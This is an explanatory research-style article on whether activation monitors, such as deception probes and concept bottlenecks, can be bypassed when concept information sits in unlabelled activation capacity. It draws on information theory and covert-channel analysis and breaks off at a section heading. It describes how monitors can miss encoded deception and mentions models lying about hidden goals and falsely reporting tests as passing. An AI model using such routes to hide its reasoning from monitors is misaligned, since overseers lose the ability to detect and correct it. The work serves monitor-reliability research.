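# Can supervised concept channels in activation monitors be bypassed through unsupervised capacity?

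## Supervised concept channels and the activation space outside them

An activation monitor reads a neural network's internal numbers while the network runs and reports whether a named concept, such as deception or harmful intent, is present. Most monitors are trained on examples that people or other models have labelled for the concept, and they learn a score that predicts those labels. This score, called a supervised concept channel, depends on a small part of what the network computes. The rest of the internal state, which no label constrains, is the network's free capacity. The worry is that information about a concept may be stored in the free capacity, or drive behaviour from there, while the concept's score stays low.

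Suppose a coding agent tells its user that every test passes. At the last word of the report, the network's internal state is a list of 4,096 numbers, from which the monitor computes a deception score of 0.03, below the alarm threshold of 0.5. The tests may in fact pass. They may also fail, and the model may have misread the log, which would make the report false but not deceptive. Or the internal state may encode the failure in a pattern across the 4,096 numbers that barely affects the score. An overseer who sees only the score cannot tell which of these is true.

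### Probes: reading beside the computation

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input or token. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, monitors usually read the residual stream, a running vector that each layer reads and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the update at layer ℓ roughly as

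h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

where the attention term brings in information from other tokens and the MLP term transforms what is already at this one. Every later layer therefore receives the accumulated sum of everything earlier layers wrote. No axis of the residual stream has a special status, so a concept may lie along any direction in it, or along no single direction at all.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a finished model's activations to predict a label. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the procedure at Google DeepMind. Researchers run labelled prompts through the model, store the activations at one middle layer, and fit a function f to the labels. On a new prompt, the probe computes σ(f(X) + b), where X holds the prompt's activations, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. A result above a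 threshold τ triggers a safeguard. In the simplest case, f is linear and takes the dot product of each token's activation with a fixed weight vector w, then averages over the tokens. The probe adds very little computation because the model has already computed the activations. Google now uses probes to detect cyber misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini.

A linear probe's score for an activation depends only on the activation's projection onto w. In the 4,096-dimensional example, the activation can therefore change along 4,095 independent directions without changing the score, and the next layer takes all of them as input. More elaborate probes use more of the state, but training a probe doesn't alter the model, so it doesn't constrain where the model stores information or how it uses it.

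What a score covers depends first on the label used to train the probe. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes deception probes trained at the research organisation FAR.AI on 163,016 transcripts. The label marks statements that the model believes to be false. It does not cover deceptive intent or statements that are true but misleading. The model counts as believing a statement if, for instance, the conversation contains clear evidence for it, or the model affirms it once the pressure to deny it is gone. A probe trained on this label can therefore work as intended and still give a low score to an agent that misleads its user with carefully chosen true statements.

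The score works well for the behavior its label covers. The best probes reached an AUROC of 98.7% at spotting hidden side tasks in SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated agent jobs. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 50%. In another test, two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one of them was lying. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure. A probe still separated them with an AUROC of 99.5%, so activations can hold evidence that the visible text lacks.

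Activations from a model's original computation do not always improve a monitor much. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, trained monitors to predict whether a hint or a planted instruction had changed a model's answer. Some monitors received activations from the computation that produced the answer, while others received only the same model's activations as it reread an altered copy of the exchange, such as a paraphrase. Access to the original computation raised AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best of these substitutes, although it helped more on inputs where paraphrasing changed the model's behaviour. A monitor can evidently score well by recognising situations where a behaviour tends to occur, without reading the states that cause it.

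### Bottlenecks and side paths

The other arrangement puts the concept scores in the path of the computation. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) gave this design its usual name and form. One network g maps the input x to a short list of concept scores, and a second network f computes the output from those scores alone, so the prediction is f(g(x)). Training penalises errors in both the concepts and the output. One model graded arthritis from knee x-rays using ten concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Another identified 200 bird species using 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The jointly trained bottleneck graded knees slightly better than a standard network but made more errors on birds, 19.9% against 17.5%.

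The design is attractive because a user can edit a concept score and see how the output changes. If a radiologist sets "bone spur" to absent, the model computes the grade from the edited list. Koh and colleagues point out that the same edit does nothing in a network that merely reports its concepts alongside its answer. Editing a probe's score likewise leaves the model's output unchanged. In a strict bottleneck, everything that reaches the output has passed through the named scores. The value of this guarantee depends on whether the scores mean what their labels say, which Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) doubted in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*

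The design also needs a complete list of concepts. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) explain in *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than a hundred such models, that it assumes the input X gives no further information about the correct output Y once the concepts C are known. This is written I(Y;X | C) = 0, where the mutual information I(A;B) is the average number of bits that knowing A reveals about B, and the bar means "given". When the list is incomplete, task information is either lost at the bottleneck or leaks through in the scores.

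In practice, concept lists are incomplete. Labels are expensive, and *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) lists the cost of human annotation among the main obstacles to scaling the approach. It is also hard to know in advance which concepts a future task will need. Discovering concepts automatically has not solved the problem. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) notes that models built on machine-generated lists still tend to perform worse than unconstrained networks. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information, and they allow that a network may rely on concepts people have no words for. A complete list seems unattainable for something as open-ended as deception.

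The common remedy is a side path, which lets free capacity reach the output without passing through the supervised channels. The output then becomes f(c, ψ(x)), where c is the concept scores and ψ(x) is a set of unlabelled units computed from the input. Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on the bird task with only 22 concepts. A strict bottleneck identified the correct species 47.6% of the time. A model with 500 unlabelled units beside the 22, and an extra training term that rewarded correct predictions when the true concepts were supplied, reached 73.3%. The two models' concept scores were almost equally accurate, with AUROCs of 93.9% and 93.7%, so checking those scores against their labels would not reveal that one model uses a large unlabelled channel and the other has none.

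Koh and colleagues noted in 2020 that a direct route from input to output makes it impossible to intervene on a single concept in isolation. Designers accept this limitation for the added accuracy, and developers have since used the design in language models such as Steerling-8B. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* reports that the model's internal state splits into about 33,000 supervised concepts, about 100,000 discovered concepts and a leftover term.

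### Presence, use and bypass

Discussions of free capacity often run together three claims that need different evidence.

The weakest is presence, which means that someone can decode the concept from a part of the activation outside the channel. A second probe fitted to that part is enough to show this. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fitted directions for harmful intent in small open models in two ways, one pooling over all the tokens of a prompt and one reading only the last token. The two directions lay about 73 degrees apart, yet each still detected harmful prompts well when applied to activations read the other way. Removing the last-token direction barely reduced detection by pooling, so a monitor built on that direction would have missed a good deal of readable information about harmful intent. This redundancy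 was limited, since mean AUROC fell to about 0.60 when Llorente-Saguer removed the pooled direction and trained again, still with pooling, on what remained.

Saying that a model uses information is a stronger claim, because it means the model's output depends on that information. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make this distinction one of their principles in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. As evidence of use, they ask for an intervention in which researchers remove or change the information and check whether the later computation changes as expected.

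Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, did this with a truth probe on the language model Gemma-2-9B, instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites an activation as a sum of learned components, to compare the components the probe weights most with those that most affect the model's true-or-false answer. The two lists overlapped by only about 12%. Deleting components on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting components that only the probe weighted flipped 6%, but moved the probe's score far more. On statements not used to rank the components, the difference shrank to 12% for shared components against 8.5% for probe-only ones, so its size is uncertain. Still, much of what moved the probe's score had little influence on the model's answers.

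A network can also use a concept that linear probes recover poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studied a vision model that counts shapes in an image. In its middle layers, swapping the activations of object patches between two images changed the predicted count, even though linear probes recovered the count from those patches poorly. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from the same kind of patch with over 90% accuracy, but swapping had no effect. This is one small model on artificial images, but it shows that a probe's failure to find a concept does not prove that the network isn't using it. Interventions can mislead as well. Hu and colleagues note that when researchers delete part of a network, later parts sometimes compensate, so an unchanged output is weak evidence that the deleted part was unused.

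A bypass occurs when the behaviour tied to a concept goes ahead while that concept's channel reads low. Information about the concept can be present and used outside the channel without a bypass. For example, a model might store information about deception in several places and act on all of them, but the monitor would still work if the supervised score rose every time. To show a bypass, a researcher has to establish the behaviour by some means other than the channel and record the channel's score on the same input. For a probe, this evidence shows only a false negative, which can have other causes. The label may never have covered the case, or the input may differ from the training data. Kramár and colleagues, for instance, found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. To show that free capacity carried the behaviour, a researcher also has to intervene on the unlabelled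 part of the activations and change the behaviour while the score stays low.

In a strict bottleneck, a bypass is possible only if some score carries more than its label. A side path provides a bypass by design, but how much the model comes to rely on it during training is an open question. A model's computation does not have to pass through a probe, so a probe-based monitor depends entirely on a correlation between score and behaviour that nothing in the model enforces. Llorente-Saguer reports a case in which score and behaviour separated without weakening detection. In models from which others had removed the mechanism for refusing requests, probes detected harmful intent as well as before, to within 0.003 AUROC, even though the models no longer produced the refusals that normally accompany it.

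### What a low score has to guarantee

The operator of a monitor needs a low score to mean that the behaviour is absent, up to a known miss rate, on deployment inputs. The probability of a score below τ, given that the behaviour occurs, must therefore be smaller than some tolerable ε.

Llorente-Saguer's best direction had a mean AUROC of 0.982, but at a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms it caught 79.7% of harmful prompts, missing about one in five even though nobody was trying to evade it. A dedicated safety classifier with an AUROC of 0.94 caught 30% at the same false-alarm rate. A high AUROC therefore doesn't settle whether a monitor can be bypassed, and any claim of bypass has to show more misses than this baseline. For a related reason, Barez and colleagues accept probes for detection and early triage but consider them inappropriate for evaluating a model's alignment or safety.

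Information theory and older research on covert channels, which are unintended routes for information in a system, put limits on what free capacity could carry. Experiments on concept bottleneck models and on language models with labelled and unlabelled channels measure what it carries in practice. Work on probes and concept erasure extends the question to ordinary language models. Studies of monitors under optimization pressure, where training or selection favours some outputs partly by how a monitor scores them, test whether the scores still match behaviour when a mismatch is rewarded.

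## Information theory and covert-channel analysis of unsupervised capacity

Let C be a concept such as deception, K the supervised reading of it, and R the free part of the activation. All three vary from input to input. The uncertainty about C before anyone looks at the activation is its entropy, H(C), measured in bits. A yes/no concept that is present half the time has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that is nearly always absent has much less. In these terms the mutual information I(C;K) is H(C) − H(C|K), where H(C|K) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows K. A reader who learns K first and R second therefore gains, in all,

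I(C;K,R) = I(C;K) + I(C;R|K)

This is the chain rule. The first term on the right is the score's contribution, and the second is what the free part adds for a reader who already has the score. The second term cannot exceed H(C|K), so the free part can add less when the score is more accurate. This term is an unreliable measure of what a monitor misses, because it can be zero even if the free part holds the whole concept, and when it is large, a search of the free part alone may still find nothing.

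### Copies, parities and error flags

Suppose first that C is a fair bit, K always equals C, and R contains a second copy of C. R adds no information about C once K is known, so I(C;R|K) = 0. Yet I(C;R) = 1, and R alone could replace K, so later layers might take the concept from either. The monitor works while K stays accurate, because a low score means that the concept is absent. But editing K would not control the behaviour if later layers read the copy. If further training or unfamiliar inputs made K unreliable but left the copy intact, the behaviour could also occur despite a low score. Experiments with side paths are needed to determine whether trained models come to rely on such a copy.

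Let K and R be independent fair bits, and let C be their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Neither K nor R alone gives any information about C, but together they determine it, so I(C;K) and I(C;R) are both zero and I(C;R|K) is 1 bit. Any probe trained to predict C from R alone would perform at chance, however powerful it was.

This K's score is no better than chance, so nobody would deploy it as a monitor. In a more realistic version, the score is right on 90% of inputs, its errors are equally common whether or not the concept is present, and R contains a flag that is 1 exactly when the score is wrong. The flag alone carries no information about C, but the flag and the score together determine C exactly.

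| Case | I(C;K) | I(C;R) | I(C;R), given K |
|---|---|---|---|
| R copies C, K is perfect | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C is the XOR of K and R | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| K is 90% accurate, R flags its errors | 0.53 | 0 | 0.47 |

A later layer that reads both parts could act on the true value of the concept on exactly the inputs where the monitor fails. A developer who searched R for the concept would miss this. They would have to search for the score's mistakes instead, or give K to the second probe as an extra input.

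Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, split what two sources reveal about a third variable into four parts: information unique to each source, redundant information that either source supplies, and synergistic information that only the combination supplies. The chain rule's second term, I(C;R|K), is R's unique information plus the synergy, while I(C;R) is R's unique information plus the redundancy. The copy case is pure redundancy and the XOR case is pure synergy. The split depends on how redundancy is defined, and Williams and Beer's definition has at least one odd result. If the target consists of two independent fair bits and each source reveals a different one, the definition counts one bit as redundant, although the sources share no information.

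Williams and Beer also stress that mutual information is an average over outcomes, so two sources can provide the same amount of it while informing about different outcomes. Their worked example has three equally likely outcomes, which here could be an honest statement, a mistaken one and a deceptive one. If K reveals only whether the statement is mistaken, and R reveals only whether it is deceptive, each provides 0.918 bits about the outcome. K would therefore give a monitor as much information as R would, but a monitor built on K could not tell a deceptive statement from an honest one.

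Some evidence suggests that trained networks make heavy use of joint readings. For *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) recorded the size of each attention head's output while language models wrote 100-token answers. (Attention heads are the units that move information between tokens.) For every pair of heads, they estimated how much of the information that persisted over time was redundant and how much was synergistic. Synergy dominated in the middle layers and redundancy in the early and late ones. In Pythia-1B, which has public training snapshots, this pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads reduced accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding it to random or redundant heads did.

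This result makes it harder to assume that inspecting parts of an activation one at a time will find everything in it. It does not show that any model stores deception as a parity, since the researchers reduced each head to a single number and measured no labelled concept. They also worked only with pairs because a full decomposition over all of a model's units is intractable, as *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) notes.

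### Room for a message

The chain rule describes how information divides between K and R, but not how much R could hold. We can estimate this roughly by treating each dimension of the activation as a Gaussian channel, the standard model of a noisy line. One layer writes a number X whose mean square, or power, is at most P. A later layer receives Y = X + Z, where Z is noise with variance N. Vu points out in *Gaussian Channels* that without a limit on power the capacity is infinite, since any number of messages could be spaced far enough apart to be distinguished despite the noise.

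If the noise is independent of the signal, then

I(X;Y) = h(Y) − h(Y|X) = h(Y) − h(Z)

where h is the version of entropy for continuous quantities. A Gaussian variable with variance v has h = ½ log2(2πev), and no other variable with that variance has more. Y has variance at most P + N, so

I(X;Y) ≤ ½ log2(2πe(P + N)) − ½ log2(2πeN) = ½ log2(1 + P/N)

The two sides are equal when X is Gaussian with power P. The capacity is therefore ½ log2(1 + SNR) bits per dimension, where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio P/N.

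*Information Theory & Coding* (Wang, 2020), a set of lecture slides, derives the same formula geometrically. In n dimensions, received vectors almost always lie within a sphere of radius √(n(P + N)), and noise spreads each message over a smaller sphere of radius √(nN). The ratio of their volumes, (1 + P/N)^(n/2), is the largest number of messages whose spheres fit without overlapping.

With 4,096 independent dimensions and an SNR of 0.01 (the signal has a hundredth of the power of everything else in the activation), the total capacity is 4,096 × ½ × log2(1.01), or about 29 bits per token position. A yes/no concept needs one bit. On the same assumptions, a monitor with 1,000 independent supervised directions would still leave 3,096 dimensions unsupervised, with a capacity of about 22 bits.

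This calculation describes an idealised channel and does not measure any model. It assumes that the noise is Graussian, equal and independent across dimensions, that the signal's power is spread evenly, and that the reading layer has the right code. Real activations are correlated, which lowers the capacity. If they behaved like 400 independent dimensions at the same SNR, it would be about 2.9 bits. Unequal noise can raise the capacity. Lecture notes from Ben-Gurion University cover parallel Gaussian channels that share a power limit, where the best allocation puts more power into the quieter channels, so a writer adapted to the noise can do better than an even spread. The "noise" is also mostly the network's other content, which is not random to the network. The figure of 29 bits could therefore be wrong by a large factor in either direction, but a single bit would still fit unless the figure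 were too high by a factor of about 30.

Capacity is also a limit that only long codes approach, so 29 bits of capacity does not mean that a layer can reliably read 29 bits from one token. Suppose a single bit is encoded as one fixed pattern across all 4,096 dimensions for yes and its negative for no. At an SNR of 0.01, the best possible decoder makes an error less than once in ten billion readings. At an SNR of 0.00034, the capacity formula still gives one bit per token position, but the decoder gets a single reading wrong about 12% of the time.

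A message that fits in the unsupervised capacity is not necessarily hidden, because a new probe, given the right labels, could also find a pattern that a later layer can read easily. Even so, *Your Model Is Leaking* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model's residual stream can carry added information that output checks and trained detectors miss.

### Fifty years of covert channels

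Computer security researchers studied a similar problem long before language models. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. Blocking access to files is not enough. The program could encode data in the bill for its services, which the owner must see. It could open and close a file in a pattern that another program detects by trying to open the same file. It could also vary its ratio of computing to disk use, which changes the machine's speed in a way that another program running on it can measure.

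Lampson sorted these routes into storage that another program can read, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which are "not intended for information transfer at all". Lampson also observed that, with suitable coding, a channel can carry data reliably, though perhaps very slowly, however faint its effect, as long as that effect is not zero.

Later usage shifted. *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, a short retrospective by Millen, counts storage routes as covert channels too and treats the abuse of a permitted channel as information hiding, where two parties may communicate but only about certain subjects. By that definition, free capacity is closer to information hiding, because designers add a side path so that unlabelled information can reach the output, and a transformer's residual stream exists to pass information between layers. Since the route is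 permitted, the question is whether it carries information that the supervised score should have reflected.

Lampson's surest remedy is total isolation, which forbids the confined program from calling any other program. A strict concept bottleneck is similar because the output network receives only the concept scores, but those scores can carry extra content, as the bill can in Lampson's example. Lampson judged total isolation impractical and suggested that a customer who can accept some leakage should instead bound the capacity of the covert channels.

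Millen's *Covert Channel Capacity* (1987) measures capacity by treating a whole computer as a communication channel from one user, X, to another, Y, with everyone else's activity as part of the channel. The capacity is the mutual information I(X;Y), maximised over all possible distributions of X's inputs. It therefore doesn't depend on how X currently behaves, although it still varies widely with what the other users do. Maximising also suits the threat, because a Trojan horse, a program planted to leak data, would be written to use the input distribution that leaks the most.

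Millen's worked example is another form of the XOR case. A machine has two states and flips whenever any user enters a command, so Y observes the XOR of two parities, one for X's commands and one for everybody else's. The capacity from X to Y is one bit per observation if the others' parity is constant, and zero if it is a fair coin. But an observer who also knows the others' parity can recover X's exactly. A later layer is in this position because it receives both K and R. An analyst who treats one of them as random noise can therefore compute a capacity of zero for a channel that transmits without error.

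The same paper discusses a stricter test, non-interference, which requires that deleting all of X's commands never changes what Y sees. Passing it guarantees zero mutual information if X's commands are independent of everyone else's. Failing it does not prove that information flows, as the machine with the fair coin shows. The interventions that establish use in a neural network are a counterpart to this test.

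By the 1990s the US government had turned these ideas into a three-step procedure for evaluating secure operating systems. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), written for the National Computer Security Center, describes the procedure.

1. Identify the channels. Analysts go through the specification and source code and list each shared variable with the operations that can alter it and the operations that can view it.
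2. Estimate each channel's maximum bandwidth, in bits per second. The estimate assumes that only the sender and receiver are running and that there is no noise, so that it errs on the high side. One channel in a version of Unix worked by filling a shared system table, which caused another program's attempt to open a file to fail. It could carry about 48 bits per second.
3. Handle the channels. Developers can eliminate a channel by ending the sharing, limit its rate with noise or delays, or record its use in an audit log to deter people from exploiting it.

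The guide repeats rough limits from the Department of Defense's evaluation criteria. Channels below 0.1 bits per second are acceptable, faster ones should be open to audit, and those above 1 bit per second should be eliminated or slowed where possible. Gligor concedes that no specific policy justifies these values. Auditing is also difficult because the operations that exploit a channel have innocent uses too, and auditors often cannot tell the two apart from a log. A monitor of free capacity would face the same difficulty, since every layer writes to that capacity during ordinary computation.

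### When one bit matters

Measuring a covert channel in bits per second suits someone worried about large files, but Gligor gives two examples of how badly the measure can mislead. In the first, a system holds 10,000 satellite images and has a covert channel that carries 10,000 bits per second. An hour of leakage exposes at most 18 images, less than 0.2% of the collection. In the second, a system generates 64-bit encryption keys that last for an eight-hour session. A channel of 0.1 bits per second, a hundred thousand times slower, leaks a whole key in under 11 minutes.

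Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, showed that a channel with zero capacity can still deliver messages without error. In their example, the first bit takes 1 clock tick to send, and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. Sending n bits therefore takes 2^n − 1 ticks, and the long-run rate, n/(2^n − 1), falls to zero as n grows. Yet the channel sends 4 bits without error in 15 ticks. They proposed supplementing capacity with a small message criterion, in which the designer specifies how long a message can tolerably leak, in what time and with what fidelity.

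For a concept monitor, the message is typically one bit long and may be needed for only a single decision. The relevant measure is therefore how accurately later layers could recover the concept from R when the model acts. That accuracy can be close to perfect even if the information R carries about the concept is close to zero when averaged over a whole conversation, or over a million ordinary conversations.

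Averages are even more misleading for rare concepts. A concept present in 1 input of 10,000 has an entropy of only about 0.0015 bits per input, because a guess of "absent" is nearly always right. If R contains a perfect copy of the concept, I(C;R) is also 0.0015 bits, which an evaluator might round to zero. For a concept present in half of all inputs, the same figure would mean that R allowed a guess about 52% accurate. A leak measured in bits therefore means little unless it is divided by H(C), which here gives 100%. Such small quantities are also difficult to estimate from data. Specific information, as Williams and Beer call it, breaks the average down by whether the concept is present. The copy supplies 13.3 bits on the rare inputs that contain the concept and almost nothing on the others.

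A different response is to replace the average with a worst case. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, imagine an adversary who sees Y and wants to guess some secret U that depends on X. The system's designer does not know which secret it is. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the factor by which seeing Y can multiply the chance of a correct guess, taken for whichever secret makes that factor largest. This sounds impossible to compute, but for discrete variables it reduces to a short formula:

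L(X→Y) = log2 Σ_y max_x P(y|x)

For each possible value y, take the highest probability that any x gives it, add these up, and take the logarithm.

If a binary channel flips a fair input bit 25% of the time, each output has a probability of 0.75 given the input that makes it most likely. These two probabilities sum to 1.5, so the maximal leakage is log2(1.5) = 0.585 bits. Someone who sees the output guesses the input correctly 75% of the time instead of 50%, an improvement by a factor of 1.5. The mutual information of the same channel is 0.189 bits. Issa and colleagues prove that maximal leakage is never smaller than mutual information and that the ratio between them has no upper limit. At an error rate of 49%, for example, maximal leakage is about a hundred times larger than mutual information.

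The measure also handles rare concepts, because it depends on which values of X are possible and not on how likely they are. A perfect copy of the 1-in-10,000 concept therefore leaks a full bit, even though it hardly helps someone who already guesses "absent" every time. The leakage is this high because the measure also covers secrets that are more detailed than the concept. Suppose a secret has 10,000 equally likely values, one of which occurs exactly when the concept is present. A blind guess succeeds once in 10,000 tries. The best guess with the copy succeeds twice as often, which corresponds to one bit of leakage.

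L(C→R) is small when R rarely contains C. Suppose R contains C on only one input in a thousand, chosen without regard to C, and is blank on the rest. Issa and colleagues' formula for a channel that erases its input then gives log2(1.001), or about 0.0014 bits. As they explain, they assume a designer who can tolerate a disclosure as long as it is improbable. An operator who fears a rare but catastrophic bypass cannot make that assumption, and would need a separate bound for each situation in which the behaviour matters. L(C→R) also omits what R reveals only in combination with the score. It is zero in the XOR case, so an evaluator would need the conditional version, which measures what R leaks to someone who already has K.

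### Where the analogy fails

Classical covert-channel analysis assumes a deliberate sender. Someone has to plant a Trojan horse, which, according to Millen's retrospective, must find the sensitive data, encode it and leak it over a long period to a cooperating program running at the same time, without setting off alarms. These demands were a reason to doubt that covert channels were a practical threat, although Millen reports that an authority in the field said yes when asked whether anyone had tried to exploit one.

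In a monitored network, the sender and receiver are layers of the same model. Training adjusts them together to reduce a single loss, which is lower when later layers can use the information that earlier layers encode. A shared code can therefore develop without anyone intending it, so this condition for a covert channel is far easier to meet in a network than between two programs on a secure computer.

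Millen maximised over inputs because an adversary would. Ordinary training gives a network no incentive to pack as much information as possible about a concept into the dimensions that a monitor ignores, especially if the monitor plays no part in training. The 29 bits are therefore an upper limit, and a typical model should be expected to store less. That expectation would have to change if training rewarded outputs that the monitor was supposed to prevent.

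Side channels, the subject of Issa and colleagues' paper, are a closer match because they leak information as an unintended by-product of a system's design. Their first example is an encrypted remote login that sends each keystroke as it is typed. The timing of the packets reveals something about which keys were pressed, and earlier researchers had used such timings to shrink the search for a password by a factor of at least 250. However, the eavesdropper in this example has to work out the code alone, while a network's later layers learn it during training.

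Some parts of the procedure in Gligor's guide transfer to transformers better than others. The first step relies on code in which an analyst can see that most operations never touch a given variable. All layers of a transformer share the residual stream, so the list of possible channels would include nearly everything. Early flow analysis had a milder form of this problem, and Millen recalls that it found channels that didn't exist. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) adapts the tradition to the outgoing messages of AI agents. It keeps the principle that a claim about a covert channel must state the channel's capacity, but it also notes that the classical methods apply to systems that an analyst can read.

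Adding noise can limit the rate in a network, but it also disrupts normal operation. Moskowitz and Kang calculated this tradeoff for a shared database in which any user can veto an update and can therefore signal by vetoing. Random vetoes from other users obscure the signal. By their formulas, if thirteen other users each veto 10% of the time, the channel's capacity falls from 1 bit per attempt to about 0.15, but an ordinary update then needs nearly five attempts on average instead of one. In the Gaussian calculation, reducing 29 bits to one would require raising the noise about thirtyfold. Since that "noise" includes the rest of the model's working state, the model would probably be useless long before its free capacity was too small for a yes/no concept.

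A security policy prohibits a flow of information, such as any transfer from a secret process to a public one. The operator of an activation monitor only wants to prevent a bypass, since a language model may need to represent deception to summarise a novel or recognise a scam. The most relevant information measure is therefore I(C;R | K low), computed only over inputs that the monitor has passed. It measures whether the information is present, not whether the model uses it, so a small value is some reassurance, but a large value shows only that the model has the information a bypass would need.

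## Experiments on concept scores that carry more than their label

Even in a strict concept bottleneck, a score can carry more information than its yes-or-no label because it is usually a number between 0 and 1. Scores of 0.73 and 0.78 both mean "probably present", but a later layer can respond differently to them. Researchers call these scores soft, and call scores rounded to 0 or 1 hard. Concept leakage is any information a score carries beyond its label.

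*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) illustrates leakage with an animal classifier whose concepts include "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so correct labels for these concepts cannot distinguish them. But the concept network could score fur slightly above tail for every cat and tail slightly above fur for every dog, and the output network could then tell them apart by comparing the two scores. If both scores stayed above 0.5, the concept predictions would still be correct.

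A code like this raises the concept loss very little. Suppose a concept is present in every image, and the network scores it 0.99 for one of two equally common classes and 0.98 for the other. The standard concept loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, so it rises from 0.010 to 0.020 on half the images, or by 0.005 on average. The output network can then use the score to tell the classes apart, which can reduce its own loss by as much as ln 2, or 0.69. If training minimises the sum of this loss and a weighted concept loss, the code can lower the total until the weight exceeds about 135. A smaller gap between the scores would raise the concept loss even less.

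### Three ways to train a bottleneck

Koh and colleagues described three ways to train the concept network g and the output network f.

- In independent training, g learns to predict the concept labels, and f learns to predict the output from the true labels. f first meets g's scores at test time. (Teacher forcing applies the same idea in language models.)
- In sequential training, g learns in the same way, and f then learns from g's scores.
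- In joint training, both networks learn at once by minimising L_y + λL_c, where L_y is the output loss, L_c is the concept loss and λ is the weight on the concept labels.

The first two methods produce the same g, so its scores contain the same surplus information in both. Of the two, only sequential training lets f learn to use that information. Joint training does too, and it also rewards g for adding more.

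*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* reports an early test on knee x-rays. Margeloiu and colleagues trained bottlenecks on one of the ten clinical concepts at a time and measured the error in the predicted arthritis grade. Predicting the grade from one true label gave errors of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. Independent and sequential bottlenecks did about as well. Joint bottlenecks had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 that a joint model reached with all ten concepts. In the joint bottlenecks, a single score named after one clinical sign therefore carried most of the information the model used to grade the knee.

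The same researchers computed saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of an input influences a result. On the bird task, even with independent training, the score for wing pattern depended on the whole bird, and the score for leg colour did not depend mainly on the leg. They cautioned that existing saliency methods may not work well for concept bottlenecks.

Later evidence avoids that problem. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) built a bird model that computes each concept score from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, so they could see exactly which patch produced it. With the standard CUB labels, which are identical for all images of a species, the patch lay near the correct body part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The model was largely using the head, which identifies the species well,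 to infer what the rest of the bird should look like. When joint training was added, a simple classifier's accuracy at identifying species from the concept scores rose from 43% to 55%, while concept accuracy fell from 90% to 71%.

### Leakage without an incentive

Leakage can occur without joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) removed every four and five from a standard collection of handwritten digits and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. They trained a concept network to recognise two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". The correct label was always "no", so the labels contained no information. They then froze this network and trained a second one to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, but the second network was right 69% of the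 time.

This happens because a soft score depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between yes and no. A digit that looks a little like a four scores slightly higher than one that looks nothing like it, even if both scores round to "no". The "four" score correlated at −0.72 with the main direction along which the images varied, and that direction alone predicted parity with 86% accuracy.

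*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) reproduced the effect in two dimensions. The concept is whether a point lies in the upper or lower half of a plane. Each half contains two clusters at different heights, one for each output class, so the concept label doesn't help predict the class. But the soft score rises with height, so the four clusters get different scores. A classifier given the soft scores was right 86% of the time, compared with 50% for one given rounded scores.

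Concept scores can predict an outcome even when the concepts are meaningless. Mahinpei and colleagues defined each of 100 concepts by a random plane through the space of images, labelling each image by the side it fell on. Soft scores for these concepts predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 92% accuracy. A model's ability to predict an outcome from its concept scores is therefore poor evidence that the named concepts are related to the outcome.

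Leakage grows when the concept list lacks something the task needs. In another of their experiments, the output depended on whether at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but a jointly trained bottleneck received labels for only two of them. The two true labels alone allow at most 75% accuracy, because they determine the output only when they agree, which is half the time, and otherwise both outputs are equally likely. The bottleneck's accuracy exceeded 90%. Each of its two scores predicted its own concept with an AUROC of at least 0.97. Each also predicted the missing concept with an AUROC of about 0.75, compared with 0.5 for a score that carries information only about its own concept.

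### Measuring the surplus

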